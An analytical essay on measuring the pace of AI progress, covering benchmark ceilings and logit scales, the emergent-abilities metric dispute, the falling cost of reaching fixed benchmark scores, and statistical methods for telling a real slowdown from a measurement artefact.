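Broader measures moved much less. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are half a point apart on Epoch AI's index, although one scored four times as high as the other on ARC-AGI-3. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Willison (2026) quoted Artificial Analysis's finding that it scored 61 on the company's index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Within a week, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Astra six points ahead, a solid gain but far smaller than the one on ARC-AGI-3.

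ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, and the results partly support this. Even with the standard set-up, its score of 62.7% is 5.8 logits above the March record, which is progress at about three times the pace on FrontierMath. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more moves than people even in games they could finish. Instead it found that once a model works out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. So success within each game may be close to all or nothing. The evidence supports a jump in the ability to learn unfamiliar games, though the scoring and settings exaggerated it. There is little evidence of a jump in general ability.

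### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument in 2022 and 2023, about model size rather than dates. Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", skills on which small language models do no better than chance and models above some size suddenly do well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) covers both this claim and the 2023 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued that the choice of metric may have created the jumps. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its digits are right. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. On smoother metrics, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct text, many of the published jumps became gradual curves.

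Later work has found jumps that remain under smoother metrics. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tracked models' performance on multiple-choice exams during training. Performance rose sharply only after the training loss, the model's average error in predicting text, had fallen below a threshold. This held whether they measured accuracy, the probability of the correct option or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes that the abilities "evaporate" and cites tasks such as modular arithmetic where the jump remains. It also criticises a test for emergence that requires the total rise to be 100 times the typical step between model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% reach only 8.5 on that test, although most people would call the last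 step a jump.

A smoother metric alone can't settle whether a jump is real, because a probability is also bounded and can flatten near its lower end. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) avoids much of this difficulty by training the same small model many times from different random starting points. Even on a continuous measure of error, the runs that had learned the skill formed a separate cluster from those that had not. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found several continuous measures changing abruptly at the same moment in training. This evidence comes largely from small models and narrow tasks, but it refutes the claim that scoring explains every jump. The arithmetic of the 2023 reply still holds wherever a test requires a complete and exact answer.

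### Jumps that no change of metric removes

Changing the metric stretches some parts of a scale and compresses others, but keeps the results in the same order. It can make a steep rise look gradual only if there are intermediate results. Two clusters with no results between them remain separate on any scale, so the repeated training runs are the clearest evidence of a real jump.

Nobody trains a frontier model dozens of times to measure how much its scores vary, so evidence that a jump at the frontier is real has to be weaker. A jump is probably real if the odds of success rise much faster than before on a test whose scores were already well clear of both the floor and the ceiling, and if the test, its scoring and its settings stayed the same.

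The first version of ARC-AGI comes closest to meeting these conditions. Chollet and colleagues recount that the winning program scored 20% in 2020 and that the best score was still only about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in between. A score of 34% is on the steep part of the logistic curve, where steady gains in the relevant skill would have been easy to see, but the record had risen only about 0.7 logits in some four years. During 2024 it rose 1.8 logits, first to 55.5% with methods that adapt to each puzzle as they solve it, and then to 75.7% in December with a preview of OpenAI's o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called the o3 result a qualitative shift.

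The size of the jump is less certain than its existence. The o3 preview used a lot of computing, and the version that OpenAI released scored 53% at its medium setting. ARC Prize also believes that later models learned from large numbers of similar puzzles, because Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning without being told it. But a new method had given models a skill that scaling alone had not. The 2024 competition entries reached 55% on limited hardware, and language models that don't reason before answering still did badly in March 2026.

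### Why the launch date changes the measured speed

A benchmark's reported speed depends on where the best models are on its curve, and so on when its designers released it and how hard they made it. Suppose frontier models gain two logits in a year, and an analyst measures that year on six benchmarks of different ages, each with equally difficult items:

| Best score at the start of the year | Best score at the end | Gain (points) |
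|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 5% | 28% | 23 |
| 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |
| 88% | 98% | 10 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

The models and the year are the same in every row, yet the gain varies more than tenfold. If several groups release hard tests in one year, scores on those tests will tend to rise steeply at the same time a year or two later, which will look like a surge across the field. An apparent lull will follow when the tests reach their ceilings together.

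A benchmark's lifespan is a little more informative, because it covers the whole curve. If all items are equally difficult, climbing from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 logits. If the difficulties are spread evenly over eight logits, the same climb takes 9.4 logits, about 60% more. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about a year and a half, and ARC-AGI-3 under six months. Faster model progress probably explains part of this decline, but ARC-AGI-3's squared scoring and the change in how ARC Prize ran the models also shortened its lifespan.

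In autumn 2026, two benchmarks with scores near opposite ends of their ranges gave very different pictures of the same generation of models. The record on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 0.05 points from GPT-6 in September to GPT-6.2 in November. On DAYJOB, GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8% of attempts, a rate that could rise several-fold if the model became a few percentage points more reliable on each item of the marking scheme.

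## The falling cost of a fixed score as a measure of progress

Scores mislead at both ends of a benchmark's range, so an analyst can pick a score in the middle and track the cost of reaching it. The fixed-score cost at each date is the lowest price at which any model, new or old, reaches that score.

If the price falls from P1 to P2 over m months, the yearly rate of decline is

yearly rate = (P1/P2)^(12/m)

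A price that drops from 8 cents to 1 cent over 18 months falls fourfold a year. Some analysts give the percentage fall per quarter instead. If the price falls by a fraction q each quarter, it falls by a factor of 1/(1-q)^4 a year, so a price that halves every quarter falls 16-fold a year.

### Why a ceiling does not bend the trend

Suppose a benchmark has equally difficult items, the best model gains one logit a year, and the price of any given capability falls tenfold a year. An analyst fixes the score at 73%, which the best model reaches in year 1.

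| Year | Best score | Gain (points) | Lowest price of 73%, per question | Fall over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | | $1.00 | |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | $0.10 | 10-fold |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | $0.01 | 10-fold |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | $0.001 | 10-fold |

The best score shows a false slowdown, while the price of reaching a fixed score falls at a steady rate. Scoring 73% on the same items takes the same capability in year 4 as in year 1, so prices from different years are comparable. The analyst doesn't have to convert scores to logits, and the method works for any test on which more capable models score higher. A hidden ceiling doesn't distort this measure if the chosen score is well below it. Faulty items slightly raise the capability needed to score 73%, but by the same amount every year.

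By tracking the price of a fixed score, an analyst can keep using a benchmark long after it has stopped separating the best models. However, the price of reaching 73% doesn't show how far the best models have moved beyond that score.

### Epoch AI's estimate of September 2026

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on each of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Coarser evidence suggests a similar pace back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

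The rate of decline varies widely around the average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on the game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The rate depends more on how long ago a model first reached the score than on the subject. The price falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, just after a model first reaches a score, and 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

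Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about 30 cents a question, and just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. They put the fall in cost at 725-fold. Over 18 months, that is 81-fold a year (725^(12/18)), about six times the average rate.

Most of the difference comes from the age of the score. An 81-fold fall per year is a 67% fall per quarter, almost exactly the rate Epoch AI found for newly reached scores. But the rate should have slowed during the 18 months as the score aged. If it slowed steadily towards the two-year figure, a typical new score would have become somewhat over 100 times cheaper in that time, or about 25-fold a year. The rest probably comes from comparing only two models, an expensive one at the start and a very cheap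 one at the end, whereas an average includes every model between them. The rate also depends on the dates used. Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini, but the full o3 came out in April. If the 30 cents was the full model's price, the fall took 15 months and the rate was about 190-fold a year.

TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) gives the threshold on this exam as 81.25%, which is probably the 75% threshold stated differently. A model that can solve 75% of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest will, on average, get a quarter of the remaining 25% right and score 81.25%.

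### The 2025 estimate

Epoch AI had published much higher rates 18 months earlier. Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year on six benchmarks, with a median of 50-fold. For each threshold, Adamczewski listed the models that were cheaper than every earlier model scoring at least as high, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their prices.

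The list has six models for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, from GPT-4 in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), to Microsoft's small Phi 4 in December 2024, at $0.12. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but the first and last prices alone imply a 27-fold annual fall. Nearly all of the fall had happened by May 2024, when a Google model cost $0.13. A fixed score avoids the benchmark's ceiling, but an analyst can still set it too close to what guessing would earn. GPT-4 scored only 33% on this test, where blind guessing earns 25%, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its scores on the test at about three points.

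The fastest rate, about 900-fold a year, comes from four models released within seven months of one another. Extrapolating from seven months to a full year magnifies any irregularity in release timing. The median rate also depends on the period chosen. It rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when Epoch AI removed all models from before 2024.

The two estimates, 50-fold and 13-fold a year, don't show that the fall in prices has slowed. Adamczewski mainly used prices per token and left out reasoning models because they generate many more tokens than other models. The newer estimate counts the cost of answering a question. The benchmarks and thresholds also changed, so comparing the estimates has the same problem as comparing scores in an unlinked series.

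### GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a recent example from a composite index. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Astra had come out only about 75 days earlier. The cost of a newly reached score usually falls 66% a quarter, which would have brought it to about 41% of its starting level in that time.

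The formula gives a fall of roughly 10,000-fold a year in this case, which is not credible. Two models released weeks apart can show that the cost fell but can't establish a yearly rate. Astra's price may also be too high a starting point, because a cheaper model from another company may already have reached the same score in September.

Newer models are not always cheaper. Astra's launch price per token was 2.5 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and its lower token use did not make up the difference. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) initially found that the two models scored the same on its index. With tied scores, Astra would have left the fixed-score cost unchanged, since the measure counts only the cheapest way to reach a score. When Artificial Analysis later put Astra six points ahead, the model counted as the start of a new series.

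### What else moves the price

A ceiling doesn't distort the cost of reaching a fixed score, but many other things do. The most basic limit is that the cost can be tracked only after some model first reaches the score, so the rate of decline leaves out the progress that made the score possible. If the chosen score lies above a hidden ceiling, there may never be a cost to track.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) avoids part of this problem. It divides the cost of one attempt by the chance that the attempt succeeds, which gives the expected cost of a correct answer. A model that costs 10 cents an attempt and succeeds half the time costs 20 cents per correct answer. The framework also includes the cost of hiring a human expert. If an expert charges $20 for a correct answer and the first capable model costs $5, the series records a fourfold fall, whereas a fixed-score cost series would only start at $5.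 *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that costs measured this way fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold a year on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics competition.

Chance also lowers the measured price. Suppose the threshold is 75%, the standard error of a score is three points, and a cheap model would average 72% over many runs. That model has about a one in six chance of scoring at least 75% on a single run. If there are ten such models and their scores vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is more than 80%, and the analyst records that model's price. The bias grows as companies release more cheap models, so the price seems to fall faster than it really does. Requiring the model that passed to pass a second run would remove most of the bias.

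Training aimed at the test can also lower the cost of a fixed score, because a small model that has practised on exam-like questions can reach that score without the general ability it used to require. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) measured how much this can matter by building an index of AI prices adjusted for quality, as measured by benchmark scores. Excluding the benchmarks flagged for contamination changed the yearly rate of price decline by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6, but barely altered the ranking of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. Checking only that the ranking holds up would therefore miss the error, because the rate also depends on the distances between models.

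Zhu's main estimate is also far below Epoch AI's. At constant quality, prices fell 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly by half each year. The two studies are compatible because Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu estimates price changes across all models on sale. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets something close to Epoch AI's rate, but most buyers don't. Zhu also tried the method statistical offices use for software, which follows the price of the same product from month to month. It gives a fall of only 0.10 log points a year, since companies tend to release a cheaper model and leave the old one's price alone.

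#### Prices and running costs

These figures are all prices set by sellers. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that investors are subsidising AI companies and that including the companies' losses would make the curve much flatter. A constant subsidy wouldn't change the slope, because it lowers every price by the same factor, but a growing one would make it steeper. If developers went from charging one and a half times their running costs to charging half of them, prices would fall threefold with no technical change. If that happened in one year, a true 4.3-fold fall would be measured as 13-fold. Spread over three years, it would add a factor of only 1.4 a year, so the objection is strongest for short series.

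OpenAI's 2026 models show how much of a fall in cost can come from price cuts. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports that, at the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.99 per index task and GPT-6 Sol cost $1.05, or 47% less. OpenAI had halved the price per token between the two, which accounts for the whole difference. Outsiders can't tell whether the model had become cheaper to run or OpenAI had accepted a smaller margin. A week later, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task and scored four points higher, at the same token prices except for a larger discount on cached input. Much of that improvement must come from the model itself.

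Better hardware lowers prices too. The computing costs in Epoch AI's comparison fell by a factor of hundreds of billions over about 60 years, according to TechSpot, or about 1.5-fold a year. That series ends in 2001, and recent chips have become better suited to running AI models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the capacity to run agents per unit of computing grew 1.8-fold. If both effects applied in full, hardware would explain a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. This rough calculation combines figures about different things, but it leaves a further factor of nearly five for software and pricing to explain.

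#### Tokens per task

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of an answer when models differ in how long they reason. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compares eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's list price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its bill was 38% higher, so it must have used about seven times as many billed tokens. The amount of reasoning also varied up to 9.7-fold when the same model answered the same question repeatedly.

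An analyst who tracked only token prices could therefore report a fall that no customer experienced. Zhu finds that prices per completed task stopped falling over the period the data cover, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. Epoch AI's newer estimate avoids this error by counting the cost per question. However, answering an exam question is a small part of most work. Another reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that a business also pays for retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly.

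### Cheaper old abilities and new ones

The cost of a fixed score can keep falling even if the best models stop improving. Suppose that from January 2027 no developer manages to build a model better than the best one of 2026. Engineers could still shrink existing models, chips would still improve and companies would still undercut one another, so the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond might keep falling quickly for years. An analyst who relied on that rate would miss a complete halt at the frontier, because the rate measures only how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper.

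If models stopped reaching new scores, Epoch AI's average would reflect the halt only slowly. The 13-fold figure mixes newly reached scores, whose prices fall about 75-fold a year, with scores two years old, whose prices fall less than fivefold a year. After two years without a new score, only the older, slower-falling series would remain, and the average would drop towards fivefold. An analyst who watched only the average might then report the slowdown two years late. Counting how often new series start would reveal it sooner.

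Defenders of the measure can reply that prices fall largely because researchers find ways to get the same performance with less computing, and that the same methods help at the frontier. Suppose that spending ten times as much on a question raises the capability a developer can offer by half a logit. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same budget buys an extra 0.56 logits each year. A developer can spend the saving on longer reasoning, larger models or more experiments.

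The reply depends on whether extra spending still improves capability at the top, as it does at present on at least some tests. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up rose from 17.5% at a low reasoning effort to 62.7%, so cheaper reasoning would let users afford the higher score more often. In the imagined halt, extra spending improves nothing, and lower prices would only make the same answers cheaper. We can't tell from a falling price which of these situations developers are in.

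Whether falling prices reflect progress at the frontier also depends on where the savings come from. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributes the fall to economic forces, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. Lower profit margins do not advance the frontier, but better hardware and algorithms that make every model cheaper to run do help. A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which lowers the price of the large model's abilities without extending them. *Cost-of-Pass* identifies innovations in the models themselves as the main source of savings. This supports the view that falling prices reflect frontier progress, although these innovations include small models that copy larger ones.

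The timing of past changes also offers some support. Adamczewski found that the fastest price falls began after January 2024, and Epoch AI's capability index began rising faster around April of that year. However, Epoch AI associates the faster growth of its index with reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024. The price analysis left those models out, so the two changes could easily have had different causes. Adamczewski also notes that developers seem to have tuned their models to benchmarks more since 2024, which would both lower the price of a score and raise the index.

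Both measures have moved quickly since then. Epoch AI (2026) still estimates that its index has grown 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and prices fell 13-fold a year during much of that period. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November with GPT-6.2 Sol, scored five points more than its predecessor at a token price 20% lower. This is what the reply predicts, but a period in which both measures improve can't show what would happen to prices if the frontier stopped advancing.

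FrontierMath is a more useful case because its best score rose while the cost of a fixed score barely changed. According to TechSpot, that cost changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Yet between autumn 2025 and March 2026, the best score on the hardest tier rose from 13% to 38%. The cost of a fixed score can therefore suggest a slowdown while the best models are still improving. The later drop may partly reflect changes to the benchmark, because Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the original problems in June 2026. If its cost figures use the repaired version, some cheap models may have reached the fixed score because their correct answers were no longer marked wrong.

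## What a real slowdown would be and how to test for one

"AI progress slowed this year" means that models improved less this year than last. The claim makes sense only if gains made at different levels of ability can be compared in size. Commonly used units, namely percentages, index points and hours, often lead to different conclusions about which gain was larger.

### Does "slower" mean anything without a scale?

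Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability*, an essay from August 2026, that nobody can make this comparison for AI. His first premise is that claims about speeding up or slowing down need an interval scale, on which equal numerical steps mean equal amounts of the thing measured. Celsius is one. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so "it warmed more slowly in the afternoon" is a meaningful statement. (A claim that one model is twice as capable as another needs more, a true zero.)

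The second premise is that existing measures of AI can at best put models in order. A maths test score is evidence of how well a model answers maths questions, which is evidence of how good it is at maths. Both relationships only need to be positive for scores to rank models, but they would have to be almost exact for scores to show how much better one model is than another. If Ann scores six out of ten and Bob scores four, she is probably better at maths, but that doesn't make her 50% better.

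Lewis applies this to each kind of measure:

- **Benchmark scores** flatten at both ends, and a point in the middle can stand for any amount of ability.
- **Ratings** such as chess players' Elo scores do measure something with real intervals, the odds of winning. But the best chess programs never lose to a person, and few people would call them infinitely better at chess.
- **The Epoch Capabilities Index** gets its intervals from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. Other curves also fit the data, and if the shape may differ between benchmarks, only the order of the models remains.
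- **Time horizons** have a familiar unit, but hours give odd results as a scale of capability. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.5, so, measured in hours, the step between these two releases was larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

If both premises hold, whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down depends on which scale the analyst picks. The arithmetic bears this out. Suppose the best time horizon doubles every year:

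| Year | Horizon (hours) | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings | Gain on the scale ln(1 + log2 h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 0.22 |

Progress across the same five models speeds up, holds steady or slows down depending on which of the three scales measures it. All three scales rank the models identically, so no ranking of models could show which scale is right.

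### Claims that survive a change of scale

Let c(t) be capability at time t on one scale and g any smooth, steadily increasing function that relabels it. The rate of progress on the new scale is g'(c) × c'(t), and its change over time is

g'(c) × c''(t) + g''(c) × c'(t)²

The second term can have either sign, so a suitable g can turn a slowdown into an acceleration. But if c'(t) is zero, the rate is zero whatever g is, so Lewis's argument doesn't apply to a complete halt at the frontier.

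Comparisons over the same stretch of ability also hold on any scale. If one company took eight months to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another took fourteen, the first was faster. But the frontier passes each level only once, so this method can't compare 2026 with 2025. A shortfall against a forecast also holds on any scale. If the record on Epoch AI's index ends 2026 below the range that its trend line predicts, it will still be below that range when both are converted to another scale. The forecast itself does depend on the scale, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another.

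A partial slowdown is more convincing the stranger the scale needed to remove it. Turning a tenfold fall in pace into steady progress would require counting a unit near the top of the scale ten times as much as a unit lower down, which would need a good argument. Removing a fall of a quarter needs hardly any justification. Suppose a series gains one logit a year as its score rises from 50% to 98%. If the analyst instead converts the scores with the normal curve, which statisticians use almost as often as the logistic, the yearly gain falls from 0.62 units to 0.43. The choice between two textbook formulas can therefore produce an apparent slowdown of about a third.

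Lewis allows for this. He thinks people can roughly rank the sizes of gaps they can't measure, and can see, for example, that the United States and North Korea are much further apart in democracy than Iceland and the United States. He also accepts that changing the assumed curve alters the details of Epoch AI's index but not its overall shape. His objection is therefore much stronger against claims that the pace has changed by 20% or 30% than against claims that it has collapsed.

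Another reply is that measures built in different ways agree. Ho and colleagues found that their Epoch AI index predicted the logarithm of METR's time horizons well (R² of 0.85), better than most single benchmarks did. Lewis answers that the two measures may share a distortion. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's suite consists of tiny single-step software tasks, and most of the rest are longer projects. A project is something like a chain of such steps, so a small gain in reliability per step produces a large gain in completed projects. METR's trend steepened as the best models moved from the first group to the second, at about the time the Epoch AI index also steepened. Steady progress could have produced both changes. Lewis has no direct test of this, but the possibility makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures. A shared false slowdown could arise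 in the same way if new tests separated models less sharply than the old ones.

METR's trend also held up when ErnestScribbler and Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed it under different assumptions.

A real slowdown can be defined as a drop in the rate at which the best models improve that remains under any defensible change of scale and appears on tasks the models still partly fail.

### Headroom, live items and faulty items

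The easiest test is to check whether the measure could have risen at all. The analyst lists every component of the measure and notes how far the best score is from the highest attainable one. The average is not enough, since an average of 50% can come from half the benchmarks at 98% and half at 2%, none of which can register much. For a time horizon, the warning sign is a very wide confidence interval, like the one for Claude Opus 4.6. The check can overstate the room for improvement. Fifteen points of apparent headroom may consist of broken items, or of sound ones so hard that several more generations of models will fail them.

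If some components have room, the analyst can recompute the trend on those components, using only the items that some of the compared models pass and others fail. If the slowdown disappears, it was an artefact of the items that all the models pass or all fail. But there are often few items that separate the models. According to the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot*, the frontier's progress in 2025 took place at horizons between one and four hours, where METR's suite had 14 tasks. With 14 tasks at a 50% success rate, the standard error of a model's ability is 0.53 logits, or roughly one doubling of the horizon. One model's lucky score could create or hide several months of progress. The items that separate the models may also be concentrated in one field, in which case the recomputed trend describes only that field.

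Choosing the live items by looking at the results introduces a subtler bias, because items that the newest model happened to fail will make that model look weak. The choice should rest on other models' answers or on an earlier run.

The next step is to read the failures. Suppose the best model scores 88% on 500 items, so it fails 60. Experts examine a random 30 of these and find that 18 are faulty. The best estimate is that 36 of the 60 are faulty, which puts the ceiling at 92.8%, but sampling error means the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to 47. The model's score, in logits relative to the ceiling, could therefore be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5. Because that range is so wide and there are only 60 failures, the experts should read all of them.

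Reading only the failed items also biases the result. When a marking program passes incomplete work, the mistake doesn't appear among the failures, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found many such programs. Experts also tend to accept criticism of an item more readily when they know a strong model has failed it. An auditor can reduce both biases by including passed items and hiding which ones passed.

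### A simulation of steady progress

Even before models reach a test's ceiling, the test bends the trend in scores by an amount that depends on its mix of items. An analyst can estimate this bend by simulating the scores that steady progress would have produced. The analyst estimates each item's difficulty and the pace of progress from models released before the suspected slowdown, extends that pace to the later release dates, generates many random sets of answers, and checks whether the real scores fall inside the simulated range.

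In an invented example, a test has 300 items of difficulty 0 and 200 of difficulty 3. A developer releases a model every six months, and the first four have capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 logits. The next two either keep that pace, reaching 5 and 6, or slow sharply, reaching only 4.3 and 4.6. The last column shows the steady-progress case on a version of the test in which 5% of the items in each group are impossible.

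| Model | Steady progress | Simulated range (95%) | Real slowdown | Steady progress, 5% of items impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | | 49% | 46% |
| 2 | 64% | | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | | 77% | 73% |
| 4 | 88% | | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 95% | 92% to 97% | 91% | 90% |
| 6 | 98% | 96% to 99% | 93% | 93% |

On a chart, the steady series and the slowed one both flatten after the fourth model, but the simulated ranges distinguish them. These ranges allow for chance in the answers and for uncertainty in the pace estimated from the first four models. Steady progress should produce scores of 95% and 98%, so the ceiling fully explains the plateau in the steady series. Scores of 91% and 93% fall below both ranges, and steady progress on a sound test would hardly ever produce them.

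The test has limited power. If the pace had fallen by 30%, the last two models would have scored 93% and 96%, with the first score inside the range and the second on its edge. An analyst who found nothing unusual could rule out a collapse but not a moderate slowdown.

The method fails in the last column. Those models kept gaining a full logit each, yet their last scores are almost the same as in the real slowdown. An analyst who assumed the test was sound would estimate the pace from the first four scores, predict about 96% for the sixth model with a range of roughly 94% to 98%, and wrongly report a slowdown. Because a simulation's accuracy depends on its estimate of the ceiling, the analyst has to read the failures first.

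Ho and colleagues counted false alarms for their detector of accelerations. Anyone proposing a rule for detecting slowdowns should likewise report how often it finds one when progress is steady.

### A reserve of harder tasks

An evaluator can find out whether progress slowed in the invented case by testing the models on 100 sound items of difficulty 6, written in advance. The fourth model scores about 12% on them. If progress stayed steady, the sixth scores 50%, whether or not the main test has faulty items. If progress slowed, it scores about 20%. With 100 items the standard error is four or five points, so the two outcomes are easy to distinguish.

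The reserve test has to exist before scores on the main test flatten. METR had no reserve test in May 2026 and could not add new models to its chart for six months. The evaluator should run current models on the reserve test as soon as it is ready, because companies withdraw old models and a new model's score means little without earlier scores to compare it with.

A reserve can mislead if its designers misjudge its difficulty. If the items have difficulty 10, the steady sixth model scores 2% and the slowed one 0.5%, and on 100 items both may well get nothing right. Designers can spread the reserve over several levels of difficulty, though this leaves fewer items at each level. If the items leak into training data, the reserve will make a real slowdown look like steady progress.

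### Measures with no top score

Some measures are not capped at 100%, such as ratings from head-to-head contests, the speed of a program that a model is asked to optimise, training loss, and the price of reaching a fixed score. They can show progress long after models have reached the top of an exam, though most have a limit somewhere. The price of a fixed score can keep falling even after the frontier has stopped advancing.

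Chess ratings can stop distinguishing between the strongest programs. Lewis points out that these programs would keep drawing from the normal starting position, so organisers make them start from unbalanced positions in which one side has an advantage. Without that change, the ratings of two programs of different strength would bunch together, much as exam scores do near the top.

Training loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. Suppose the unpredictable part of a text accounts for a loss of 1.0, and each generation of models halves the rest. The loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5, 1.25 and then 1.125, so the gains shrink from 0.5 to 0.125 even though each generation removes the same proportion of the avoidable loss. Nobody knows the floor exactly, so steady progress like this can look like a slowdown.

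A measure that is far from its ceiling can also misrepresent the underlying pace. In November 2026 METR published an analysis of a recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss, the loss in the first and largest stage of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, replies that public information explains most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw argues that METR should have considered this explanation, without claiming that it is certainly true. If it is true, the jump was a one-time catch-up, and the return to an ordinary pace afterwards would look like a slowdown.

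### Success on real work

Evidence from outside benchmarks is valuable because real work doesn't run out of tasks. As models improve, people give them longer and harder ones. The most detailed example is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results. On tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without human help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

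These are gains of 1.05 and 1.28 logits in seven months. Both rates are far from the floor and the ceiling, so the rise can't be an artefact of either. The rise is good evidence against a halt in 2026.

It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because OpenAI warns that its researchers changed which tasks they delegate. The effect could be large. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from a fifth to three-fifths of the total, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the models. The bias can also go the other way, since researchers may trust better agents with harder problems, which lowers the success rate. A fixed benchmark is worth keeping because it avoids both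 biases.

OpenAI's earlier figures need similar care. Its first *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, described agents as succeeding more often at increasingly complex work. The Rundown AI notes that the report's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If 40% of tasks succeed, 30% fail and 30% are uncertain, such a chart shows 57%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate for tasks of that length depends heavily on whether assisted ones count.

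In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. A count like this has no ceiling, but it measures activity rather than progress. Researchers could run twice as many experiments and learn little more, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures.

Evidence from inside Anthropic is even harder to use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check whether a ceiling, a change of scale or a change in delegated work affected the estimate.

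### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, concludes from data published by OpenAI and Google that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. He claims that agents complete far shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply, and that the length of those tasks is also growing more slowly than the charts show, so the gap is widening.

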